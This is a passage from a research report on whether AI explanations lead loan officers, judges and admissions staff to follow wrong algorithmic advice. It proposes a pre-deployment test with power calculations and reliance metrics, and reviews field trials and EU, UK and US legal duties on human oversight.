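| A university, as a proxy for gender | Goyal and colleagues | Gap widened; disclosures roughly undid this |
| Age, convictions and similar facts | Ibrahim and colleagues | No significant reduction |
| Words about the job | Schoeffer and colleagues | Gap widened |
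| A candidate's weaker qualification | Kuhl and Bush | No significant change in agreement; possible reversal later |
| True but irrelevant detail | Correll and colleagues | Agreement with a discriminatory system rose |
| The AI's supposed ethnic bias | Daish and colleagues | Fall in the gap mostly explained by chance |

None of these researchers reports measuring participants' attitude to risk, and there is no mention of it in the summary of Chan's study. There is therefore no evidence on whether the 2020 claim about risk-averse people holds for group disparity.

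Goyal and colleagues came closest to measuring temperament when they surveyed participants' trust in AI before the task. Participants with more trust made less equal decisions in the first round and were less likely to think the AI unfair when its bias operated through a university. But the researchers did not test whether the chart affected trusting people more than sceptical ones, and trust in AI is a different trait from risk aversion.

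## How to test for the effect before deployment

None of the experiments described so far tests the full claim. A bank could test it before adding explanations to the AI that advises its loan officers. It would need about 1,200 officers, old loan files, and a rule, written beforehand, for acting on the result.

### Four versions of the screen

Each officer reads loan applications and decides whether to approve them. The bank randomly assigns her to one version of the screen and keeps her on it throughout:

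| Version | What the officer sees | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application | | |
| Prediction only | The application and "approve" or "reject" | No AI | Effect of the prediction |
| Explained | The same, plus the explanation | Prediction only | Effect of the explanation |
| Explained with score | The same, plus the confidence score | Explained | Effect of the score |

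The claim depends on comparing the version that includes an explanation with the prediction-only version, which the 2020 experiment lacked. A bank that already displays confidence scores should add a fifth version, with the prediction and score but no explanation, because an explanation may have a different effect when it appears next to a low score.

### Loan files with known outcomes

To find wrong predictions, the bank can run the AI on loans that customers have already repaid or defaulted on, leaving out any it used to train the AI. Refusing a customer who repaid counts as a wrong rejection, and approving one who defaulted counts as a wrong approval. All these customers got a loan, so the test can't cover people whom earlier officers turned away.

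Officers need to see equal numbers of wrong rejections and wrong approvals from the AI. If explanations merely made officers stricter, whatever the AI advised, officers would accept more of its wrong rejections and fewer of its wrong approvals. In a test with only wrong rejections, this would look like over-reliance, but in a balanced test the two changes would roughly cancel out.

Fifty files per officer should be manageable. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people make 50 predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, in sessions of about 50 minutes. If the AI is right on 40 files and wrong on ten, as in the 2020 experiment, each officer can see five wrong rejections and five wrong approvals. Five of the ten errors should concern women. Five rejections can't be split evenly between women and men, so half of the officers could see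 three wrong rejections of women and two of men, and the other half the reverse.

The bank should balance the mistakes in this way even if the AI makes more of them about women in practice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a similar control. Its AI assessed used cars from photos and from specifications, and was set to be right on 75% of cars whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed its advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed. Since agreement had no bearing on accuracy, the display itself must have persuaded them. In the loan test, balancing the mistakes lets the bank see whether officers accept mistakes about women more readily than mistakes about men. The bank can then multiply these acceptance rates by the AI's real error rates to predict how many women and men will lose a loan they deserve.

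The workers in 2020 all saw the same ten mistakes, but officers should see different ones. If the effect of an explanation varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, using the same ten files gives the average effect a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, from the choice of files alone. Drawing each officer's ten from a pool of 80 reduces this error to 1.7 points. Officers on every version should also make the same number of decisions, because unequal numbers produced most of the apparent gain in fairness in Daish and colleagues' parole experiment.

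### Officers with something to lose

The participants should be the people who will use the system. In Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers instead. But researchers can recruit professionals in large numbers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one.

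The bank should measure officers' attitude to risk some days before they see any files, so that using the AI can't influence their answers. Lottery tasks agree poorly with other measures of risk taking, so the bank should use more than one method. An officer could play a set of lotteries, describe her willingness to take risks, and choose between safer and riskier loan portfolios. Short tests of numeracy and attention would also help, because differences in either could explain why people who avoid gambles follow an AI more. An outside researcher should keep the scores, since officers who think their manager will see them may give the answers they expect the bank to like.

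The test should penalize officers' mistakes in roughly the same proportions as their job does. If a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, a wrong approval should cut an officer's bonus by five times as much as a wrong rejection. If managers normally question officers who overrule the AI, they should do so during the test too, since some officers may follow the AI because they fear being wrong on their own.

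### What to count

The main results are how often officers follow wrong predictions and right ones. For three other measures, officers must give their own answer first, then see the AI's output and decide again.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when her own first answer was different. It excludes cases where the two agreed from the start, because following the AI and keeping her own answer are then the same. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) splits the disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who was wrong switches to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who was right keeps her answer when the AI is wrong.

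Suppose 20 officers on the prediction-only version and 20 on the explained version each judge 50 files, which makes 1,000 decisions per version. On both versions, the officers' first answers differ from the AI's on 360 files. The AI is right on 200 of these and the officers on 160. On another 600 files both are right, and on 40 both are wrong. Officers never change an answer that the AI shares. These invented results show how the measures differ:

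| Measure | Prediction only | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on right predictions | 680 of 800 (85%) | 700 of 800 (87.5%) |
| Follow rate on wrong predictions | 70 of 200 (35%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Reliance | 110 of 360 (31%) | 150 of 360 (42%) |
| RAIR | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| RSR | 130 of 160 (81%) | 110 of 160 (69%) |
| Accuracy | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |

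Officers who saw explanations followed 20 more right predictions and 20 more wrong ones, so the change does not show up in their accuracy. The same was true in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

Trust surveys can also miss a change in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Highlighted words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), but the average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. RSR fell only slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54). The true change in RSR could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 5, so the data are too noisy to support Schemmer and colleagues' inference that the highlights did not simply make people follow the AI more.

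Overall agreement with the AI is also a poor guide to how often wrong advice misleads people. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had a single AI adviser, their final answers matched its advice at similar rates on the two tasks, 86% for predicting income and 80% for predicting reoffending. But when participants started with the right answer and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 49% of the time on income and 73% of the time on reoffending.

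The bank can't tell from these measures whether the decisions are fair. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that using the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions. The bank therefore also needs to calculate the error gap, which is the share of creditworthy women whom officers turn away minus the same share for men, and a corresponding gap for customers who defaulted.

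### Relying too much, or on the wrong files

Unlike most researchers, Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as siding with the AI more often than an ideal decision maker would. In the invented results, the AI is right in 200 of the 360 disagreements, so someone who always knew which side was right would follow it 56% of the time. The officers follow it 31% of the time without explanations and 42% with them. By this standard, they under-rely on the AI with both versions, and the explanations bring them closer to the ideal rate but also make them accept more of the AI's mistakes.

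To interpret such results, Guo and colleagues split people's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here does not refer to discrimination against groups. They separate the two losses by calculating how well someone would do by following the AI exactly as often as the officers did, but choosing the best cases on which to follow it.

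With the prediction alone, officers side with the AI in 110 disagreements. If the AI were right in all 110, they would be right on those, on the 160 files where their own answer was right, and on the 600 that both sides got right from the start. That makes 870 out of 1,000:

| | Prediction only | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with perfect choices | 96% | 96% |
| Best accuracy at the officers' level of reliance | 87% | 91% |
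| Officers' actual accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Reliance loss | 9 points | 5 points |
| Discrimination loss | 6 points | 10 points |

The explanations made the officers' overall level of reliance on the AI more appropriate, but made them worse at judging when to rely on it. Telling officers how accurate the AI is might correct their overall reliance, but they need information that distinguishes good advice from bad to get better at judging when to follow it.

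No real officer could reach 96%, because she would have to know the outcomes. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark. They reanalysed responses to the law-school admission questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Following an AI too often does little harm if the person's own answer was about as likely to be wrong. Most of the participants' shortfall was discrimination loss.

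People who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently, so a test that asks for a first answer may not reflect how people use the many systems that show their advice at once. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 asked for a first answer. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the advice immediately. The bank's main test should copy the software that officers will use. If that software shows advice immediately, the bank can use the follow rates, with the no-AI version as a baseline, and have a smaller separate group answer first.

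### How many officers

Suppose the bank wants to detect a 10-point rise in the follow rate on wrong predictions, from about 35%. Some officers follow an AI more readily than others, so ten decisions by one officer carry less information than ten decisions by ten officers. The correlation between two decisions by the same officer, ρ, measures how much less. A value of 0.2 is a reasonable guess, which the bank should check in a pilot. If each officer sees m wrong predictions and the follow rate is p, then

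variance of one officer's follow rate = p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

= (0.35 × 0.65)/10 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.0637

The number of officers needed on each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect²

= 2 × 7.84 × 0.0637 / 0.10² ≈ 100

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' averages.

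The bank therefore needs about 200 risk-averse officers, 100 with the explanation and 100 without it, to find out whether explanations mislead them. Testing whether explanations mislead risk-averse officers more than risk-tolerant ones means comparing two effects, which involves four uncertain averages. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so each of the four groups (risk averse or risk tolerant, with or without the explanation) needs about 200 officers, or 800 in all. The other two versions of the screen need only 100 officers of each risk type, which brings the total to 1,200.

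The four-cell figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Plan | Officers per cell, approximately |
|---|---|
| As above | 200 |
| 20 wrong predictions per officer instead of 10 | 170 |
| Correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 330 |
| Difference of 5 points instead of 10 | 800 |
| Risk test puts 30% of officers in the wrong group | 1,250 |

The last row shows why a good measure of risk attitude matters. If 30% of the people in each group are misclassified, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 4 in the data, because 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Detecting 4 points takes 6.25 times as many people as detecting 10. The split into two groups is only for planning, and the analysis should use each officer's full score.

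Schmidt and Biessmann had about 41 workers on average in each combination of risk group and condition. With four combinations of that size and the same assumptions, an experimenter would detect a true 10-point difference between the risk groups only about a quarter of the time. Only an estimate above about 15 points would be significant, so if the true difference were 10 points, any significant estimate would exaggerate it by at least half. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, so most of them would also have been too small for this question.

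The results would support the full claim if explanations raised the follow rate on wrong predictions, raised it more than they raised the rate on right ones, and did so significantly more among risk-averse officers. Refuting the claim is harder because, with 200 officers per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between risk groups extends about 7 points either way. An estimate of zero would rule out a 10-point difference but not a 5-point one.

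### How exposure and case mix change the answer

Officers may respond to the AI differently in a test than they would at work. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a decision maker who, when the AI disagrees with her initial decision, switches to its recommendation with a certain probability. They call this probability responsiveness and argue that it depends on the cases she has seen so far. It may rise as she sees AI advice on a larger share of her cases. It may fall if she sees many predictions turn out wrong, or if a large share of them are "high risk", because she can act on only so many warnings.

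A test that shows an officer advice on only some of her files can understate the effect of showing it on all of them. Suppose her responsiveness is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of her past files that came with advice, and that following every recommendation would raise her rejection rate by 20 points. If the bank shows her advice on a random half of her files, her responsiveness settles at 0.5 and the measured rise is 10 points. When the bank later shows advice on every file, her responsiveness settles at 0.7 and the true rise is 14 points. The four-version test avoids this error because it assigns each officer to a single version.

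Comparing officers who see explanations with officers who don't also takes a large sample: 200 officers to detect a 10-point effect. If each officer instead saw five wrong predictions with an explanation and five without, she would serve as her own comparison, and about 57 officers would be enough, provided the effect was the same for everyone. But an officer who has read 20 explanations knows something about how the AI works and may use that knowledge on files without an explanation. This design would then underestimate the effect.

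The mix of cases can distort the result too. If the AI is wrong on 20% of files in the proposed test but only 5% at work, officers in the test will see mistakes four times as often as usual. Those who notice may become suspicious and follow fewer wrong predictions than they would at work, so the test would understate over-reliance. Withholding the outcomes until the end makes mistakes harder to notice, but experienced officers will still recognise some. Rejections may also be much more common in the test than at work, which could make officers less responsive to them.

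To check for these problems, the bank could give some officers a long run of files with the usual mix of outcomes and errors before the ten wrong predictions. If these officers follow more of the wrong predictions than other officers do, the main test has understated the danger.

Raji and Liu's models are plausible but largely untested. Raji and Liu simulated several judges using data from a court experiment in which one real judge had seen risk scores on every second case. Changing how often each simulated judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to tenfold for one group of defendants. But the simulated judges responded to how often they saw the score because Raji and Liu had programmed them to. Raji and Liu also acknowledge that the evidence on overload is mixed, since some researchers have found that people with limited time rely on an AI more.

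### A rule fixed in advance

A bank that has already paid for an explanation tool will be tempted to search the many measures and groups for a favourable result. It should therefore publish its hypotheses, analysis plan and decision rule before collecting data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did this for its hypotheses and analysis plan.

1. In every group named beforehand, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise in the follow rate on wrong predictions must be below 5 points.
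2. At the AI's real error rate, the gains from following more right predictions must outweigh the harm from following more wrong ones.

The first condition requires the bank to show that explanations are safe, rather than assume so until someone proves harm. Suppose the follow rate rises by 3 points among risk-averse officers, with 200 of them on each version. The interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. The rise is not statistically significant, but the explanation still fails the test because a rise of 8 points remains plausible. A strict limit requires a large test. If explanations have no effect, the bank needs about 400 officers of each risk type on each version to have an 80% chance of passing in each group, which gives it only a 64% chance of passing in both.

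The bank must choose the groups before it sees the results, because if it searches through enough groups, chance alone will make one look badly affected. The groups should include risk-averse and risk-tolerant officers, and female and male applicants. Estimates for each applicant group rest on fewer mistakes per officer, so they may need an even larger sample.

For the second condition, the bank has to replace the test's error rate with the real one. Take the invented results again, in which explanations raised the follow rate by 2.5 points on right predictions and 10 points on wrong ones. For every 1,000 applications, the effects would be:

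| AI's real error rate | Extra right predictions followed | Extra wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 5 |
| 10% | 22.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 17.5 | 30 |

At a 10% error rate, explanations would do more good than harm unless the loss from following a wrong prediction were more than 2.25 times the gain from following a right one. The bank should calculate this separately for approvals and rejections, since a default and a lost customer cost different amounts.

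These explanations would still fail the first condition. The limit exists for cases like this because a creditworthy applicant whom an officer rejects because of a persuasive explanation does not benefit from better decisions about other people. A favourable total could also hide harm that falls mostly on one group.

If only the risk-averse officers exceed the limit, the bank should redesign or drop the explanation for everyone, because a test of risk aversion would misclassify too many officers. If the result is inconclusive, officers should keep using the prediction-only screen until a larger test gives a clear result. A pass applies only to the AI, explanation and mix of applicants tested, so the bank has to repeat the test after a major change to any of them.

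## Field trials and legal duties

A court and a university have run randomised trials of algorithmic advice on real cases, so a test like the bank's is feasible in a working institution. Unlike Lane and colleagues' funding competition, neither trial varied an explanation, but both show what researchers can and can't learn outside a laboratory.

### A judge in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial and whether they must deposit money first. Court clerks calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on.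 Prosecutors couldn't choose which cases got a printout because only one clerk knew which number would come next.

The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases from the first year of a 30-month trial. The printout made almost no difference overall:

| Judge's decision | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond of up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
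| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |

The average effect was near zero, but the share of women released on a promise rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, while the share of men fell from 73.6% to 71.8%. Imai and colleagues call their evidence of a gender difference suggestive and found little effect on racial differences. By a rough calculation from their counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the effects for women and men about one time in seven.

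The trial has the same limitation as the 2020 film-review experiment. The judge saw the scores and the facts behind them together or not at all, so the trial can't separate their effects. The judge also saw printouts in only half the cases, so on Raji and Liu's account the trial could understate the effect of providing them in every case. Imai and colleagues assume that a printout in one case doesn't affect decisions in others, and report some evidence for this assumption.

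### Mistakes that leave no record

To measure how often a judge follows wrong predictions, a researcher has to know which predictions were wrong. Suppose an AI wrongly labels 100 defendants "high risk", and the judge jails 60 and releases 40. The 40 stay out of trouble, so court records show that the AI was wrong about them, but they can't show whether the other 60 would have done the same if released. A researcher who counted only the visible mistakes would conclude that the judge had rejected every wrong prediction, when she had followed 60% of them.

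Imai and colleagues approach the problem by sorting defendants, in theory, by what they would do. "Safe" defendants would not commit a new crime whatever the judge decided, "preventable" ones would do so only if released, and "risky" ones would do so either way. Useful scores should make a judge stricter with preventable defendants and more lenient with safe ones. Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because the judge can't both jail and release him. But if the scores make the judge detain more preventable defendants, there should be less crime:

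rise in detention of preventable defendants = fall in the new-crime rate / share of defendants who are preventable

In Dane County, 28.0% of defendants committed a new crime when the judge had no printout and 27.3% did when the judge had one, a difference well within chance. Even if that difference were exact, its implications for the judge's decisions would depend on the share of defendants who would commit a new crime only if released, which random assignment doesn't reveal. If that share were 7%, the judge would have detained 10 percentage points more of these defendants with the printout than without it. If it were 35%, the increase would have been only 2 points.

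For this estimate, Imai and colleagues had to assume that the judge knew nothing relevant that was missing from their data. This is doubtful, since defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job and family. The researchers therefore also calculated how much their results would change if the assumption were false.

### Two scores for one applicant

Lenders and universities have the same problem, because they never learn how the people they reject would have done. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by asking only whether a different score would have changed the decision. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers randomly chose which of two models it came from. Despite the paper's title, the officers saw no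 measure of uncertainty.

The models were about equally accurate but scored 14,305 applicants differently, typically by about two points. Officers admitted 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference, and that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But when only 4% of applicants get in, a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which is a large difference to that person.

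The experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but disregarded small differences, and it had no group without scores. It also can't measure over-reliance, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so officers might respond more to a recommendation to admit or reject.

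The design did solve an ethical problem. Deliberately giving officers a worse score for some applicants would have harmed those applicants, so the researchers used two models they could defend equally well. A bank could likewise randomise explanations on live applications if it had no reason to think either version of the screen was worse. It could not plant wrong predictions in live applications, so the proposed test uses old loan files.

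### Green's case for testing first

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that agencies should have to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable.
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight.
3. A rule that merely requires a person to be involved therefore gives false reassurance and shifts blame onto that person.
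4. So an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

Green supports the first premise with 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Several of these seven recommend explanations to help people understand the algorithm.

To support the second premise, Green cites experiments in which explanations raised trust in wrong advice. Green also cites a study in which London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. But Green acknowledges that staff in a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Lee and colleagues add that these workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a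 supervisor's approval.

The premise is therefore too strong if it means that oversight always fails, but the conclusion doesn't require that. Testing is worthwhile only because people can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes, and an agency needs to find out whether its own staff will.

A case in Detroit illustrates the third premise. Police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even when an investigator is careless, the people who chose such a system share the responsibility.

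Green proposes that developers first study lay people using the algorithm, then the professionals who would use it at work. An agency would adopt it only if these experiments suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it. The agency would also publish its evidence, get approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the system.

A serious objection is that the full test proposed for the bank needs more loan officers than many agencies employ, though about 200 officers would be enough to detect a 10-point average effect. Agencies that buy the same software could share a test. But Green notes that people's responses depend on local details, so each agency would still have to check its own results.

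Testing also delays tools that work. If an AI with explanations would prevent 50 wrongful loan refusals a month, a six-month delay for testing would leave 300 people wrongly refused. Without a test, though, a tool that caused 50 more wrongful refusals a month could go on doing so for years. Dane County's method reduces the delay because half of the cases get the new tool immediately. But it exposes real people to an unproven system, so it suits tools that have already passed a test on old cases.

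The hardest objection to answer is that test conditions are artificial. Green replies that experiments with lay people are quick, can be large, and reveal some of the same behaviour that experts show. That is a good reason to use them to find problems early, but they can't establish that a system is safe. Even real judges may behave differently in an experiment, where nobody will go to jail. Monitoring after adoption would help, and Green suggests tracking how often staff override the algorithm. But override records, like court records, often don't reveal the algorithm's mistakes when people follow them. An agency would learn more if it kept randomly varying what some staff saw.

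### What EU law requires for the person who decides

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring. It divides legal duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a bank, which uses it.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's text of Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to competent people.

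Awareness is a weak protection against over-reliance on AI. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read a warning that AI makes mistakes followed its wrong advice about as often as people who hadn't. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness rule will be hard to enforce, and that the Act neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance because it focuses on providers. For example, if a bank questions every officer who overrules the AI, the provider can't remove the pressure to agree with it by adding a warning to the manual.

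These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an older system and its existing explanations without having to meet these duties.

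### What the person affected can ask for

Article 86 gives a separate right to the person affected by the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that use the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

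An explanation shown before a decision can mislead the decision maker and change the outcome, but the same explanation can help the affected person challenge the decision afterwards. For example, a loan officer might be persuaded by the employment gap in Chan's second experiment, but the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate and could see at once what was wrong with that reason.

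A bank that removed explanations from its officers' screens would therefore still have to give one to an applicant covered by Article 86. A clear letter to the applicant would not prove that the officer had judged the case independently, because she might have adopted the AI's reasons as her own and repeated them in the letter.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that deployers could build the applicant's explanation from material supplied under Article 13. This would save work, but anything missing from that material would also be missing from the explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that software-generated explanations are inadequate for this purpose and that "explanation" should be read more broadly.

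The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than the others. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not expressly change that. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the Article 86 right starts on the later date.

### No explicit duty to test explanations

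None of these articles expressly requires anyone to measure whether an explanation makes people follow more wrong predictions. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that assess creditworthiness, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but it doesn't require them to run an experiment. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against requirements that include Article 14. A regulator could read this as a reason to ask for evidence about users' behaviour, but the article doesn't specify such a test.

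The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that machines make alone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the restriction doesn't cover a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI's recommendation, unless she just rubber-stamps it. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

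Regulators need a way to recognise rubber-stamping, but how often an officer agrees with an algorithm is a poor test. Green describes guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a warning sign. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 files. An officer who catches all five mistakes and accepts everything else agrees with it 95% of the time. Another who overrules it on 20 files at random agrees only 80% of the time and looks more independent, but on average catches one mistake and wrongly overrules 19 correct answers.

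Britain kept the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions when it left the EU. In 2020 its data protection regulator advised that human involvement must be meaningful, and that rubber-stamping a decision would not exempt it from the rule. Parliament revised the rules in 2025. In a survey that is now four years old and included the British guidance, Green found no policy that required agencies to test how people worked with an algorithm before adopting it.

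The United States has narrower rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives credit applicants something similar to Article 86 by requiring lenders to tell them the main reasons for a refusal, whether or not the lender used AI. For decision makers, the nearest equivalent is the FDA's condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. None of these rules requires a trial of how explanations affect decisions.

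In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score that is not allowed to change any sentence serves no purpose, and that judges often can't tell when a score has influenced them. A field trial like Dane County's can detect such influence across many cases, but not for an individual defendant.
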